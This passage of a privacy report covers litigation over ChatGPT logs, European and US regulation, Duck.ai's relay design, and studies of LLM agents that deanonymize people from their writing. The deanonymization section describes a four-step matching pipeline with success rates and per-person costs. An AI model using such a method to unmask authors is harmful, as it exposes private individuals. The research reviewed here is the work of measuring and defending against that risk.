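OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations involving the publishers' work. Wang refused and ordered it to produce the whole sample. In its appeal to Stein, OpenAI (2025) argued that, by the publishers' own admission, more than 99.99% of the chats had nothing to do with their claim about ChatGPT's answers. In a letter that Willison (2025) quotes, it had told Wang that no court lets people who sue Google dig through the private emails of tens of millions of Gmail users.

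OpenAI's concern about the users was reasonable, since almost all of them were uninvolved in the lawsuit and had no say in it. But if OpenAI had run the search itself, the publishers would have had to rely on its choice of search terms. They also needed the irrelevant chats to calculate what share of all chats repeated their articles.

Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. OpenAI had relied on an earlier wiretap case, but Stein thought ChatGPT users had a weaker privacy interest than people whose calls the government had recorded. Users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily, and the company kept them in the normal course of business. He also found no rule requiring a court to choose the least burdensome way of obtaining evidence. National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the safeguards he considered: the reduction to 20 million chats, the removal of identifiers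 and a protective order restricting who could see the material.

Under Stein's reasoning, a company that keeps chats for its own purposes will find it harder to argue that a court should not have them, so retention matters for privacy. Like OpenAI, Anthropic has faced a demand for chats, and it says it was willing to produce five million conversations in a separate case.

In mid-December 2025 OpenAI delivered the sample with more than 19 billion redactions. Wang calculated that this was over a thousand per conversation and called the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a less redacted version on 22 January, but the publishers complain that it still masked many of their own names and web addresses. Lighter redaction made it possible to learn more from the chats but also exposed more of what users had written. OpenAI says it has imposed tight access controls to prevent the Times from copying or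 printing chats unrelated to the case. Such controls matter because a text can identify its writer even without a name.

### What OpenAI could still retrieve

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million logs from before the company introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*). These appear to be two collections that the publishers describe in their motion, of 78 million and 10 million conversations. OpenAI had assembled the larger one by June 2023 for an internal project called Giraffe, which tested whether ChatGPT repeated copyrighted material.

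The publishers say OpenAI had already de-identified these chats while it was telling the court that de-identifying 20 million would be hard. They also report that OpenAI replied in May 2026 that the 78 million conversations had been available since April 2025 on a machine it had set up for the publishers to inspect its training data. If so, the publishers' lawyers could have opened the chats throughout the months when OpenAI argued that giving them access would violate users' privacy, but evidently nobody on their side had noticed.

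The publishers' main accusation concerns whether OpenAI could search its chat logs. In May 2025 Monaco declared that OpenAI had no way to search a large set of logs for specific content, and that even a trial version would take considerable work. He testified in person in January 2026. Wang found him poorly prepared and OpenAI's lawyers obstructive, so she ordered a second session. The publishers say he then admitted that OpenAI had been able to search its logs and had compiled the de-identified collections. Much of this testimony is blacked out in the public version of their motion, so outsiders cannot compare it closely with his earlier declaration.

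The publishers filed their motion for sanctions against OpenAI on 9 July 2026. A lawyer for the New York Daily News accused the company of two years of misrepresentations (O'Brien and Noveck, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI replied in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid proving their case (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*, 2026). In early November the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide the main dispute without a trial (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

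### What the case revealed about deletion

The publishers accuse OpenAI of destroying billions of conversations that users had deleted or had held with their history turned off. OpenAI has said it cannot restore them. The publishers had court orders, expert witnesses and a strong motive to find surviving copies, so their failure to recover these chats is stronger evidence than OpenAI's help pages that deletion works.

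The publishers also say OpenAI kept deleting chats after 13 May 2025, and that more than a million chats chosen for the sample disappeared before it could hand them over. OpenAI replaced those, along with 731,402 others lost to a processing error. The publishers put the replacements at 10% of the sample, though their figures come to nearer 9%. Wang said in February that there was an ongoing issue about "how and whether" OpenAI had complied with her order.

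The publishers go further and argue that OpenAI took no steps to comply. That is hard to reconcile with the October agreement they signed, which mentions separate data tables that OpenAI created in response to the order. Perhaps OpenAI set aside some kinds of data and missed others. OpenAI told users who deleted chats that summer that it was keeping those chats against its will, while its opponents told the court that it was deleting chats it should have kept.

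The case also clarified how OpenAI stores chats. The company keeps recent chats, including those users have deleted, in searchable tables for 30 days. It then deletes the ones marked for deletion and compresses the rest for long-term storage. Monaco said in August 2025 that he knew of no earlier attempt to retrieve individual records from OpenAI's main offline store, but within months the company had retrieved and decompressed millions of them. OpenAI can therefore still read compressed chats, though finding them may take effort.

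Internal copies are harder to account for. OpenAI's de-identified copies can remain after a user deletes a chat, so the text of a spring 2023 conversation deleted a year later could still be in the Giraffe collection. A user clearing their history would have had no reason to know the collection existed.

Deleting a chat from the provider's servers may also leave a copy on the user's device that can be used in court. The Washington Post's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations* reports a dozen court cases over two years in which the public record cited chatbot transcripts. Many of the transcripts came from the users' own devices. A Missouri man had let an officer search his phone without a warrant, and in Michigan a defendant's lawyer had volunteered his client's devices.

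### Italy's fine and its annulment

Regulators can investigate without a lawsuit. In its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024*, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (2024) traces its inquiry into ChatGPT to a software fault on 20 March 2023 that showed people the titles of other users' chats. OpenAI confirmed that the fault could also have exposed subscribers' names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of their payment cards.

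Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. In April it suspended the ban, subject to nine conditions. OpenAI had to explain to users and others how it trained on their data, give them a way to object, and stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training. OpenAI chose "legitimate interests" as the new basis and added an opt-out form. Many of the controls European users have today therefore originated in a regulator's order.

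The Garante also demanded written answers about how ChatGPT worked and what had happened on 20 March. OpenAI confirmed that it trained on material from users, public data and licensed data. It also handed over its data protection impact assessment, an internal analysis of the risks to people whose data it uses. Users have no right to demand this document. The first draft was dated 24 February 2023, almost three months after ChatGPT's launch.

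In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. It concluded that the company had failed to report the March breach to the regulator, had not shown that it identified a legal basis before training began, had explained its practices inadequately, and had no system for checking users' ages. It also found that OpenAI had not carried out a public information campaign as instructed. The Garante ordered the company to run a new one for six months on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online.

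OpenAI appealed, and on 18 March 2026 the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026) annulled the decision. Under the GDPR, a company answers on cross-border matters to the regulator of the country where it has its main EU base. Ireland's authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that base on 15 February 2024, a few weeks after the Garante opened its formal case. The Garante argued that it kept power over violations already complete by then, but the court held that the Italian regulator should have passed the unfinished case to Ireland.

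The annulment neither confirmed nor rejected the Garante's privacy findings. The court did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the rules, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026). OpenAI's answers about its training sources also remain on record, because they do not depend on whether the fine was lawful. They are now harder to find, since the Garante took the decision off its website before the ruling, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

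### What users can request about themselves

Users in the EU can ask a company for a copy of their personal data under Article 15 of the GDPR. The company normally has a month to reply, and must say why it uses the data, how long it expects to keep it and who receives it. In 2023, in a case against the Austrian postal service, the EU's highest court ruled that a company must name the actual recipients if the person asks, unless it cannot identify them or the request is excessive. A ChatGPT or Gemini user could therefore ask which contractors received their chats, which the privacy policies usually do not reveal. California gives its residents a similar right, and its attorney general concluded in 2022 that this right covers inferences a business has drawn about them.

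The right of access works best for records filed under an account. If the night nurse who asked about her lithium requested her data from Google, the company could easily find the conversation in her history. A search under her name would not find the copy its reviewers had read, because that copy was disconnected from her account. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a company that no longer needs to know who someone is does not have to collect extra information just to answer a request. If it can show that it cannot identify the person, the right of access no longer applies. California's law likewise does not require a business to re-identify data to answer a request.

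The European rule has an exception that could help her if she supplies additional information that allows the company to find the record. She could send Google the exact sentence about the animal hospital and ask it to search the reviewed copies. Google would then have to consider whether she wrote it, because a colleague who read it over her shoulder could make the same request, and giving someone else the whole chat would be a worse breach than refusing to search.

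A user would also have to accept the company's word on whether it could search for her chats. The publishers suing OpenAI received a similar answer about its logs and needed two rounds of sworn questioning to challenge it. She can complain to a data protection authority, which can question the company about this. Effective de-identification makes it harder for users to find out about the remaining copies of their chats, but a company that de-identifies chats badly can also say that it cannot find them.

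### Suing over what only the provider can see

People who sue a provider have to describe what it did before they can see its records. In July 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed a proposed class action that accused Google of using Gemini to track private communications in Gmail, Google Chat and Google Meet. According to Law360's *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now*, the plaintiffs had not been specific enough about which data Google accessed or what future harm they might face. The judge allowed them to amend the complaint.

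American courts require a complaint to contain enough facts to make the accusation plausible, and plaintiffs usually can't demand internal documents or question employees until they pass that test. This protects companies from having to open their files to anyone with a suspicion. But in a case like this one, the facts a plaintiff needs to make the complaint specific are in those files.

Browser recordings are little help in checking whether Gemini has read someone's Gmail, because the emails are already on Google's servers and Gemini could read them without the user's computer sending anything new. Recordings would be more useful to the people suing Perplexity over its Comet browser, who allege that the data left their own machines.

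In *Soo Park v. Thompson* (2017), the federal appeals court that covers California held that plaintiffs may plead facts they believe to be true without direct knowledge if only the defendant holds the evidence. They still need something that makes the belief reasonable. A Gmail user could point to a summary that Gemini had written above a private email, which would show that it had processed the message. Dated screenshots of the settings could show whether the user had agreed to that processing. It would be much harder to show that Google had kept the text or used it for another purpose.

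The judge's other objection concerned future harm. Plaintiffs who want a court to order a company to stop a practice generally have to show a real and immediate threat that it will affect them again, which is difficult if they cannot tell whether it is happening now. The court considered only the complaint, so the dismissal does not settle whether Gemini read anyone's messages without permission.

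### The FTC and broken privacy promises

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate a company's privacy claims without finding a user who can prove what happened. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and a company that breaks a privacy promise may be deceiving its customers. The agency can demand documents and testimony before deciding whether to bring a case, and can order companies to answer questions for a general study. For one such study, in September 2025, it ordered seven companies offering AI companions, including OpenAI, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet, to explain, among other things, how they used personal information from conversations.

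The FTC's 2021 case against Everalbum, which ran the photo-storage app Ever, shows what the agency can do about training data. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had told users it would not apply face recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on, when for most users it was on by default and they could not turn it off. According to the FTC, Everalbum also combined millions of faces from users' photos with public datasets to develop face-recognition technology, which it sold to businesses. The company had promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, but the FTC alleged that it deleted none until at least October 2019.

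Those users could not discover this, because their photos disappeared from the app when they left. The FTC could compare the promise with what the company had stored.

Everalbum settled without admitting the allegations. The order required it to delete the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts, any face data it had derived without users' consent, and the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos. An AI chat provider under a similar order could have to delete a model it had trained on chats in breach of its promise, which might cost it far more than a fine.

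The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive promise, and Everalbum paid nothing. The agency can seek penalties if a company later violates an FTC order. Users cannot sue under the FTC Act themselves, so they depend on the agency to investigate. The agency also has to confirm that a company deleted what it was ordered to delete. In Everalbum's case, the order required a written statement from the company, sworn under penalty of perjury.

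## Duck.ai: an intermediary that promises no link to the user

During the lawsuit over its stored chats, OpenAI could still sort many of them by country and account. Duck.ai, a chat service from the US search company DuckDuckGo, is designed to keep such details from the companies that run the models. Without creating an account, a user opens a web page, picks a model and types a question. DuckDuckGo's servers send the question to OpenAI, Anthropic or another model provider and return the answer.

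Every internet request includes the IP address the reply should go to. DuckDuckGo removes the user's address and sends the prompt from its own, so requests from all Duck.ai users look to OpenAI as if they come from a single customer. The provider still receives the full prompt, as DuckDuckGo acknowledges in *Do any of these providers see my prompts?*

DuckDuckGo's boldest claim is about personal details that people type into a prompt. The company says in its *Duck.ai Privacy Policy and Terms of Service*, last updated on 16 November 2026, that "no one can tell (including us and the underlying model providers)" whether the user or somebody else submitted them. The claim is easier to accept about the model providers, which never receive the user's IP address, than about DuckDuckGo, which receives both the address and the text.

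### From 30 days to zero retention

When DuckDuckGo launched Duck.ai in June 2024, as DuckDuckGo AI Chat, it said its agreements with model providers required them to delete any saved chats within 30 days and barred them from training on the chats. *Private, Useful, and Optional AI*, published by DuckDuckGo in March 2025, repeated both promises. Neither announcement mentioned that the formal policy, by March 2025 at the latest, allowed safety and legal compliance exceptions to the 30-day deadline.

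DuckDuckGo then made the promise stricter. When it added voice chat in February 2026, it said that neither it nor OpenAI would keep any conversation data after the chat ended, according to MacRumors' *DuckDuckGo Adds AI Voice Chat to Duck.ai With Privacy Protections* (2026). By 4 December, DuckDuckGo's *How does Duck.ai protect my privacy?* listed zero data retention, or deletion straight after the reply, for every provider.

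The November policy still gives the 30-day limit and describes zero data retention as a feature of "some models". A provider that kept a chat for ten days would meet the limit in the policy but break the promise on the help page. The policy also names together.ai as a provider and the help page does not, so DuckDuckGo may have been slower to update the policy.

Under an ordinary agreement, OpenAI keeps prompts sent through its API in its logs for 30 days. Zero data retention keeps them out of the logs, but the text must still be in a computer's memory while the model processes it. OpenAI and Anthropic may keep Duck.ai chats in memory for up to an hour so that they don't have to process the whole conversation again when the user sends the next message. DuckDuckGo says they never write this copy to disk.

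Anthropic may also keep chats where the law requires it or "as necessary to combat malicious use". DuckDuckGo gives no time limit for this exception, so a user whose harmless question looked suspicious to Anthropic could not tell how long the company would keep it. DuckDuckGo lists no such exception for Microsoft's Azure, which is a backup for both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. A question to Claude could therefore fall under different terms depending on whether Anthropic or Microsoft handled it, and users cannot read the contracts to compare them.

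### What a user can check from the browser

In the tracking study by Jazlan and colleagues, Duck.ai's page sent requests only to DuckDuckGo's own addresses. Anyone can repeat that check, but it doesn't show where data goes after it reaches DuckDuckGo's servers. For example, an outside company scans uploaded images and files for child sexual abuse material. DuckDuckGo says it does not pass on the user's IP address, which suggests that its own servers forward the files. If so, a recording of the browser's traffic would not show that the outside company had received them.

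Duck.ai saves recent chats on the user's device by default. In most browsers, a technically minded user can find them with the developer tools. In DuckDuckGo's own browser the chats stay on the device but do not appear in those tools, so they are harder to inspect.

A user can also look for signs of what DuckDuckGo passes on. DuckDuckGo's *What information does Duck.ai share with model providers?* says that it estimates the user's region from the IP address and sends the provider the date, the user's time zone and preferred units. It sends the nearest city only if the user turns that setting on. With the setting off, a user could ask in several new chats which town she is in. If the replies kept naming the right town and she had never typed it, she would have reason to doubt the promise. A wrong answer or a refusal would be little evidence either way.

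Duck.ai's daily limit on free use offers another test. DuckDuckGo says it enforces the limit while keeping users anonymous, but neither the launch post nor the March 2025 announcement explains how. To count someone's messages, a service has to recognise a returning visitor, perhaps through a counter stored in the browser or a temporary tally for each IP address. A user who has reached the limit could try again in a different browser, then on another internet connection. If the limit still applied in the new browser but not on the new connection, DuckDuckGo would probably be keeping a record of her IP address in some form, at least for the day, though that would not mean it stored her chats.

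### What DuckDuckGo does with the text

DuckDuckGo says it stores prompts only if a user shares a conversation as feedback, but its servers analyse them. They turn each message into an embedding, a list of numbers like those OpenAI uses to match chats with advertisements. They use this to find a similar prompt in a public collection of chatbot conversations, then keep the public prompt and discard the embedding. If the night nurse asked whether her manager could change her shifts because she takes lithium, DuckDuckGo might keep a stranger's question about medication at work.

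The company also takes a random sample of individual messages and has the model provider assign each to one of about 40 topics, such as coding help or health questions. It then discards the message and stores the topic with the hour, model, subscription type, platform, and approximate country and language.

DuckDuckGo says it cannot connect these records to anyone. That is probably true when someone in the United States asks a health question in English at noon. But if a paying subscriber in Iceland asked a health question in Polish at four in the morning, the record might match only her. It would not contain her question, but someone who already knew she used Duck.ai at that hour could learn that she had asked about health.

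Two of Duck.ai's models, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 31B, run at a company called Tinfoil, in protected hardware meant to stop Tinfoil from reading the chats. DuckDuckGo labels them "zero provider visibility". The label applies only to Tinfoil. DuckDuckGo's description of its own analysis makes no exception for these models, and uploaded images leave the encrypted channel for the abuse scan. Tinfoil does not run closed models such as GPT-5 or Claude, so this protection isn't available for them.

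For voice chats, DuckDuckGo says it relays the audio through an encrypted connection that it cannot decrypt. If so, DuckDuckGo sees the user's IP address but cannot hear the conversation. That makes voice chats closer than Duck.ai's typed chats to the unlinkable service that Ken Liu described. But the model provider receives the user's voice and could identify her by comparing it with other recordings.

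### An audit of a different DuckDuckGo service

An auditor could check whether DuckDuckGo's servers log IP addresses or prompts, but the company does not appear to have published an audit of Duck.ai. It has published an audit of its VPN, which hides a user's IP address from the websites they visit. That audit gives an idea of how much work it takes to check a no-logs promise.

Szymczak and Rzepecki, two consultants from the Polish security firm Securitum, spent twelve person-days auditing DuckDuckGo's VPN between October 2025 and January 2026 (*DuckDuckGo VPN No-Log Policy Audit*, 2026). DuckDuckGo commissioned the audit. The consultants read private source code, picked live servers at random, searched them for logs and monitoring programs, and compared servers in different regions. DuckDuckGo's staff operated the administrator access to those servers during the inspection.

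Szymczak and Rzepecki confirmed all nine of DuckDuckGo's claims, including that it does not log users' activity. They also found that a broad group of people could potentially change the code, and recommended stricter login checks. At their suggestion, DuckDuckGo tightened its monitoring for unauthorised configuration changes. Their conclusions apply only to the system as DuckDuckGo had configured it at the time of the audit.

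Duck.ai would be harder to audit than a VPN. A VPN server can forward encrypted traffic without reading it, whereas Duck.ai's servers read messages, sample them and pass them on. An auditor would have to follow the text through each of those steps. Even a thorough audit of DuckDuckGo would not establish that OpenAI or Anthropic deletes the chats unless those companies also gave the auditor access.

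*BBB National Programs finds DuckDuckGo privacy claims ‘reasonable’* (IAPP, 2022) reports that the National Advertising Division, a US industry body that reviews advertising claims, found a reasonable basis for DuckDuckGo's privacy claims about its mobile app and browser extension. That spring, the security researcher Zach Edwards had recorded traffic from DuckDuckGo's mobile browser and found that it let some Microsoft trackers load on other companies' websites. DuckDuckGo's chief executive, Gabriel Weinberg, said its search agreement with Microsoft prevented it from blocking them, and the company extended its blocking that August. Users could not read that agreement, and they learned of the exception because the trackers ran in the browser, where Edwards could see them. Nobody outside DuckDuckGo could observe a similar exception for chats on its servers.

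### Paying, synchronising and giving a name

Duck.ai's more advanced models require a subscription, which cost $10 a month in February 2026. Subscribers don't need an account. DuckDuckGo assigns each subscription a random ID, and subscribers can add an email address to it. Apple, Google or the payment company Stripe processes the payment and learns who paid. DuckDuckGo suggests that customers who pay through Stripe use a prepaid card for more privacy.

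In its US subscription policy of September 2025, DuckDuckGo says the ID is not connected to VPN traffic or card details. On a help page, it promises more broadly that the ID is not connected to any subscription activity, which would seem to include chats. But DuckDuckGo has to check that a person has paid before letting her use a paid model. If her browser presented the same ID with every chat, the company could group all her chats together, even without her name. The VPN exchanges the ID for a separate signed token and presents that instead, but the audit does not cover whether Duck.ai does the same. Blind signatures can remove the need to trust the company on this point.

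OpenRouter, another gateway to many companies' models, may hide a customer's name from the model provider, but because customers have accounts, it cannot claim that it doesn't know who they are. In the test by Jazlan and colleagues, the account's name and email address appeared in data sent from OpenRouter's page, though no prompt or chat address went to a third party. They also note that services of this kind may send queries directly to the model provider instead of through their own servers. If the user's browser did so, the provider would also receive her IP address. A Duck.ai subscriber who adds her email address gives DuckDuckGo a similar way to identify her, so the company's promise not to connect the address to her chats matters more.

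When users turn on Sync & Backup to read their chats on several devices, DuckDuckGo stores the chats in encrypted form. The company says it cannot read these chats because the key stays on the user's devices, and that it deletes chats nobody has opened for 18 months. An expert could examine the code on her own device to see whether it encrypts the chats before uploading them and keeps the key there. The encryption protects only the stored copy, because DuckDuckGo's servers have already handled each prompt in readable form to get an answer. Shared links work similarly, but the link contains the key, so anyone with the link can read the chat until it expires, by default after 48 hours.

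Typing personal details into a chat weakens the protection in a different way. If the nurse signs her question with her full name, a reader would reasonably guess that she wrote it. DuckDuckGo is right that her manager could have typed it instead, but under the EDPB's draft guidelines even a probable match counts.

### If a model provider breaks its promise

The best argument for Duck.ai is that it limits the harm if a model provider breaks its promises. If a provider secretly kept every prompt, it could collect years of conversations under the name and email address of someone who used its own chatbot. From Duck.ai, it would have separate conversations, each with a date and time zone but no account to connect them. It could still learn from a conversation what the user thinks or fears, but it would find it much harder to add this to a profile. The protection works best when many people use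 Duck.ai, and it would be weak for someone in a sparsely populated time zone, such as that of New Zealand's Chatham Islands.

The May 2025 preservation order against OpenAI may have tested this, since it covered API customers without zero data retention agreements. DuckDuckGo probably had no such agreement with OpenAI, because two months earlier it was promising deletion within 30 days. In *Judge denies creating “mass surveillance program” harming all ChatGPT users*, a privacy forum thread, one user suspected that the order applied to Duck.ai through the exception for legal compliance, but got no answer. If it did, OpenAI had to keep prompts that Duck.ai users expected it to delete, but without the users' IP addresses or accounts. A participant in another thread, *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*, made the same argument.

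Anonymity may also have disadvantaged European users. When OpenAI later exempted European conversations from the data it had to keep, it would have had trouble recognising that a prompt came from Dublin if it arrived from DuckDuckGo's IP address.

### Whether trust has only moved

In *Thoughts on DuckDuckGo AI Chat?*, a forum thread started by Sprout3425 (2024), a commenter called ignoramous pointed out that the promise not to train still comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, as it does for people who buy from them directly. This is a fair objection to the training promise, but users of those companies' consumer chatbots have to opt out of training, and Duck.ai users do not. In *DuckDuckGo adds access to advanced AI models to its subscription plan*, another user asked why anyone would pay for the service unless they trusted DuckDuckGo more than OpenAI or Anthropic. A reply compared trusting DuckDuckGo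 to trusting a VPN company.

DuckDuckGo's servers receive the user's IP address and the readable text of typed chats with several competing models. If the company kept both, it would know more about some users than any one model provider does. It earns money from search advertising that it says does not rely on tracking, so being caught keeping chats would badly damage its business. But the EDPB is wary of such arguments about motive, and a company can also log data by accident or change owners.

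Using an intermediary can protect privacy even if it is no more honest than the model provider. Linking a stored prompt to a person by IP address would generally require both the provider's copy of the prompt and DuckDuckGo's record of who sent it. If DuckDuckGo kept no addresses, the provider could not trace its copy to the sender this way. But if DuckDuckGo secretly kept both prompts and addresses, it could link them itself, however honest the provider was.

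A government could also force an intermediary to start keeping records. In 2021 a Swiss legal order required the email company Proton, which did not log IP addresses by default, to log the IP address of a French climate activist. If a court gave DuckDuckGo a similar order, the Duck.ai page would look the same to a user, and a recording of her browser's traffic would still show no third parties.

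## Whether a chat with no account attached can be traced to its author

The words of a prompt can be enough to find its author, even if a service such as Duck.ai hides who sent it. On 4 August 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million web searches by more than 650,000 users for researchers, with a number in place of each user's name. AOL took the file down within three days, but people had already copied it, and New York Times reporters soon traced user 4417749. She had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, and for several people with the surname Arnold. Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, confirmed that the searches were hers.

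Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, gave the same file of AOL search histories to an AI agent that could search the web. They excluded histories in which people had searched for their own names, then chose 40 in which the searches kept returning to the same places, jobs or hobbies. The agent named ten people whom the team could confirm from public evidence. Because the team had chosen promising cases, this does not mean that the agent could identify a quarter of AOL's users.

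In a separate test on constructed records, the agent running on Claude 4.5 linked the records to the right person in 16 of 20 cases, even though it was asked only for harmless analysis. Someone using such a tool to study de-identified chats could learn a writer's name by accident.

### An attack in four steps

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether an AI agent could identify people from their online posts. They used 338 Hacker News users whose names they knew because the users had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A language model summarised each person's posts, and the team removed names, web addresses and account handles but kept employers, schools and interests. The agent then searched the web for each person. It identified 226 of the 338 (67%) correctly and 25 wrongly, and mostly gave no answer for the rest. Of the answers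 it gave, 90% were right.

For larger tests, the team replaced the agent with a fixed procedure:

1. A model extracts identifying details from a person's posts, such as job, city and interests.
2. Software turns the details into an embedding and finds the most similar profiles among the candidates.
3. A model reads the closest matches, up to 100 of them, and picks one or none.
4. The procedure scores its confidence in each match, so that the attacker can keep only the safest answers.

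The team used this to match 987 LinkedIn profiles with about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. When they set the confidence threshold so that 99% of answers were right, the procedure matched 45.1% of the profiles. An older method, adapted from a 2008 attack on anonymous Netflix ratings, matched 0.1%.

Adding candidates reduced recall slowly. At 90% precision, recall was 68% among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000. If the trend continued, it would be about 45% among a million and 27% among 100 million, but the team did not test those sizes.

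How much a person had written mattered more. The team also tried to match 9,781 Reddit users' comments in the main film forum to their comments in smaller ones. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

### What an identification costs

The web-searching agent cost $1 to $4 for each profile it tried. It identified 226 of 338 Hacker News users, so each correct name cost roughly $1.50 to $6. It identified only 9 of 36 people who had posted in a Reddit forum about software careers, so a correct name there would have cost $4 to $16 at the same price per attempt.

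Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, tried to identify people from text that resembles a chat. Anthropic had published redacted interviews in which an AI questioned 125 scientists about their work. Li selected the 24 that mentioned published research and matched six of them to specific publications. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50. Some of the matched publications were dissertations, which have one author. Others had several authors, so the match only narrowed the search to that group.

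Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". The interviewer had also asked each scientist to describe a recent project, which is one of the easiest things to look up about a scientist.

Both studies used models from around the end of 2025. Better models have come out since, so an attacker today would probably pay less than these prices.

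### How much people reveal in chats

*Trust No Bot* (2024), an early study of real chats by Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues, found personal information in 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests, where users may not think they are disclosing anything. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) reports that researchers have found email addresses, health conditions, passport numbers and locations in public collections of chats.

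Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, examined 1.24 million messages from ChatGPT histories donated by users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. A language model labelled 34.5% of the messages as containing personal information. Of these, a quarter concerned jobs or education, 19% lifestyle and habits, 12% mood or personality, and 11% location. Only 2%, or about 0.7% of all messages, contained personal identifiers. A filter that looks for names and numbers would therefore miss most of what people reveal about themselves.

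Filters also miss some of the details they are meant to remove. WildChat is a public collection of chats that users had agreed to share. Its creators removed names and email addresses automatically, but other researchers later found sensitive data still in it, and the creators had to clean it again (*AI Fiction in the Wild*, 2026).

Zaman and Garimella then removed every message in which the model found a user stating their age, sex, religion or similar facts, and asked the same model to guess the users' traits from the rest. It named the right country for 95% of the Indian users and 53% of the Pakistani users. It correctly identified only half of the women and placed none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age group. An attacker could use such guesses to narrow the search for an author, but would search the wrong group whenever a guess was wrong.

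### Three facts and 330 million people

A few ordinary facts can narrow the possible writers of a chat to one or two people. Knowing the writer's city might narrow a country of 330 million people to one million. If 1 in 2,000 people has the writer's occupation, 500 of those residents share it. Knowing the writer's birthday, even without the year, leaves about 1.4 people.

That is an average for any combination of city, job and birthday. The writer is known to fit the description, so an attacker should expect about 1.4 other people to fit it too. She would be the only match about a quarter of the time.

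Multiplying the fractions is correct only if the three facts are independent, and occupations are not spread evenly across cities. If the city had ten times the usual number of people in the writer's trade, about 14 people would match all three facts. If it had a tenth of the usual number, she would probably be the only match. Birthdays are nearly independent of the other facts, but birth years are not. Few 20-year-olds are judges, for example. An attacker can also start from a fact that isn't true of the user, if the user was writing fiction or asking for a friend.

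Lermen and colleagues cite Latanya Sweeney's finding that the combination of postcode, full date of birth and sex was enough to single out 87% of Americans.

An attacker can combine facts about the writer only if they can be linked to the same person. If she mentioned her city in one chat, her job in a second and her birthday in a third, and nothing connected the chats, the first would leave a million people, the second 165,000 and the third about 904,000. AOL's file of searches had no names but was so revealing because user numbers linked each person's searches over months. An account number links chats in the same way, even if the provider has deleted the name attached to it. A long conversation can also reveal many facts by itself. A random sample, such as the 20 million ChatGPT conversations OpenAI gave the publishers, therefore exposes most writers less than the full histories of a few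 thousand people would.

### What the attacker can compare it with

An attacker needs material that names its author to compare the text with. The Hacker News users had public LinkedIn pages, and the scientists had publications. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who openly link their accounts are easier to find than people trying to stay hidden. Many chat users have no public page that mentions the subjects they ask about, and a request to convert cups to grams contains nothing that would distinguish one user from another.

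A model provider may already have the records it needs to identify who wrote an anonymous chat, because many people who switch to an anonymous service have used the provider's own chatbot under their name. Pham and colleagues tested this on 172,509 WildChat conversations and about 4,000 between software developers and coding agents. They treated older conversations as the provider's named records and the most recent quarter as anonymous. Their program matched each anonymous conversation to the user who wrote the most similar older one, or to nobody if none was similar enough.

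The program correctly linked at least one conversation for 50% to 75% of the developers and up to about 10% of the WildChat users. Random guessing did so for at most 5% of the developers and 1% of the WildChat users. There were only about 30 developers, and they probably stood out because they kept returning to the same projects. Longer conversations were generally easier to link, and the typical WildChat user had written only 45 words in a conversation. The success rate fell as the older records became out of date.

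The team set the program to wrongly match 10% of the people who had no earlier records. That error rate would be a serious weakness in practice. If 1,000 people used an anonymous service and 100 of them had accounts with the provider, then at the WildChat rates the program would correctly link about ten people and wrongly match 90 people without accounts. The provider could require closer matches, but it would then find fewer people.

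The program could also group anonymous chats by author without knowing who the author was, imperfectly but clearly better than chance. A provider could use the method to restore some of the connections that an intermediary had removed.

Someone who knows the writer may be able to identify them from the text without a computer. If a night nurse asked about lithium and the town's only animal hospital, her manager would recognise her immediately from the question. A stranger who received the same text through Duck.ai, along with only her time zone, would first have to work out which town she meant.

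### Rewriting the prompt before it leaves the device

Users can remove identifying details, but they often don't notice them. In a study of eight people, *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), participants shared most of the sensitive information in their task materials. When a panel beside the chat flagged such details, participants began to disguise them, but they made little effort to protect anything the panel missed.

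Most of the personal details in a prompt may be unnecessary for getting a good answer. In *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) took real prompts containing at least three personal details and looked for the most heavily edited version of each that still got an equally good answer. With GPT-5, they could delete 85.7% of the details and make another 8.6% vaguer. With a very small model, they could delete only 19.3%.

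These figures show what is possible rather than what a user can achieve. The method compares each answer with the answer to the original prompt, so to use it, a user would have to send the details she wanted to hide. When models were asked to decide in advance which details an answer needed, they tended to keep too many.

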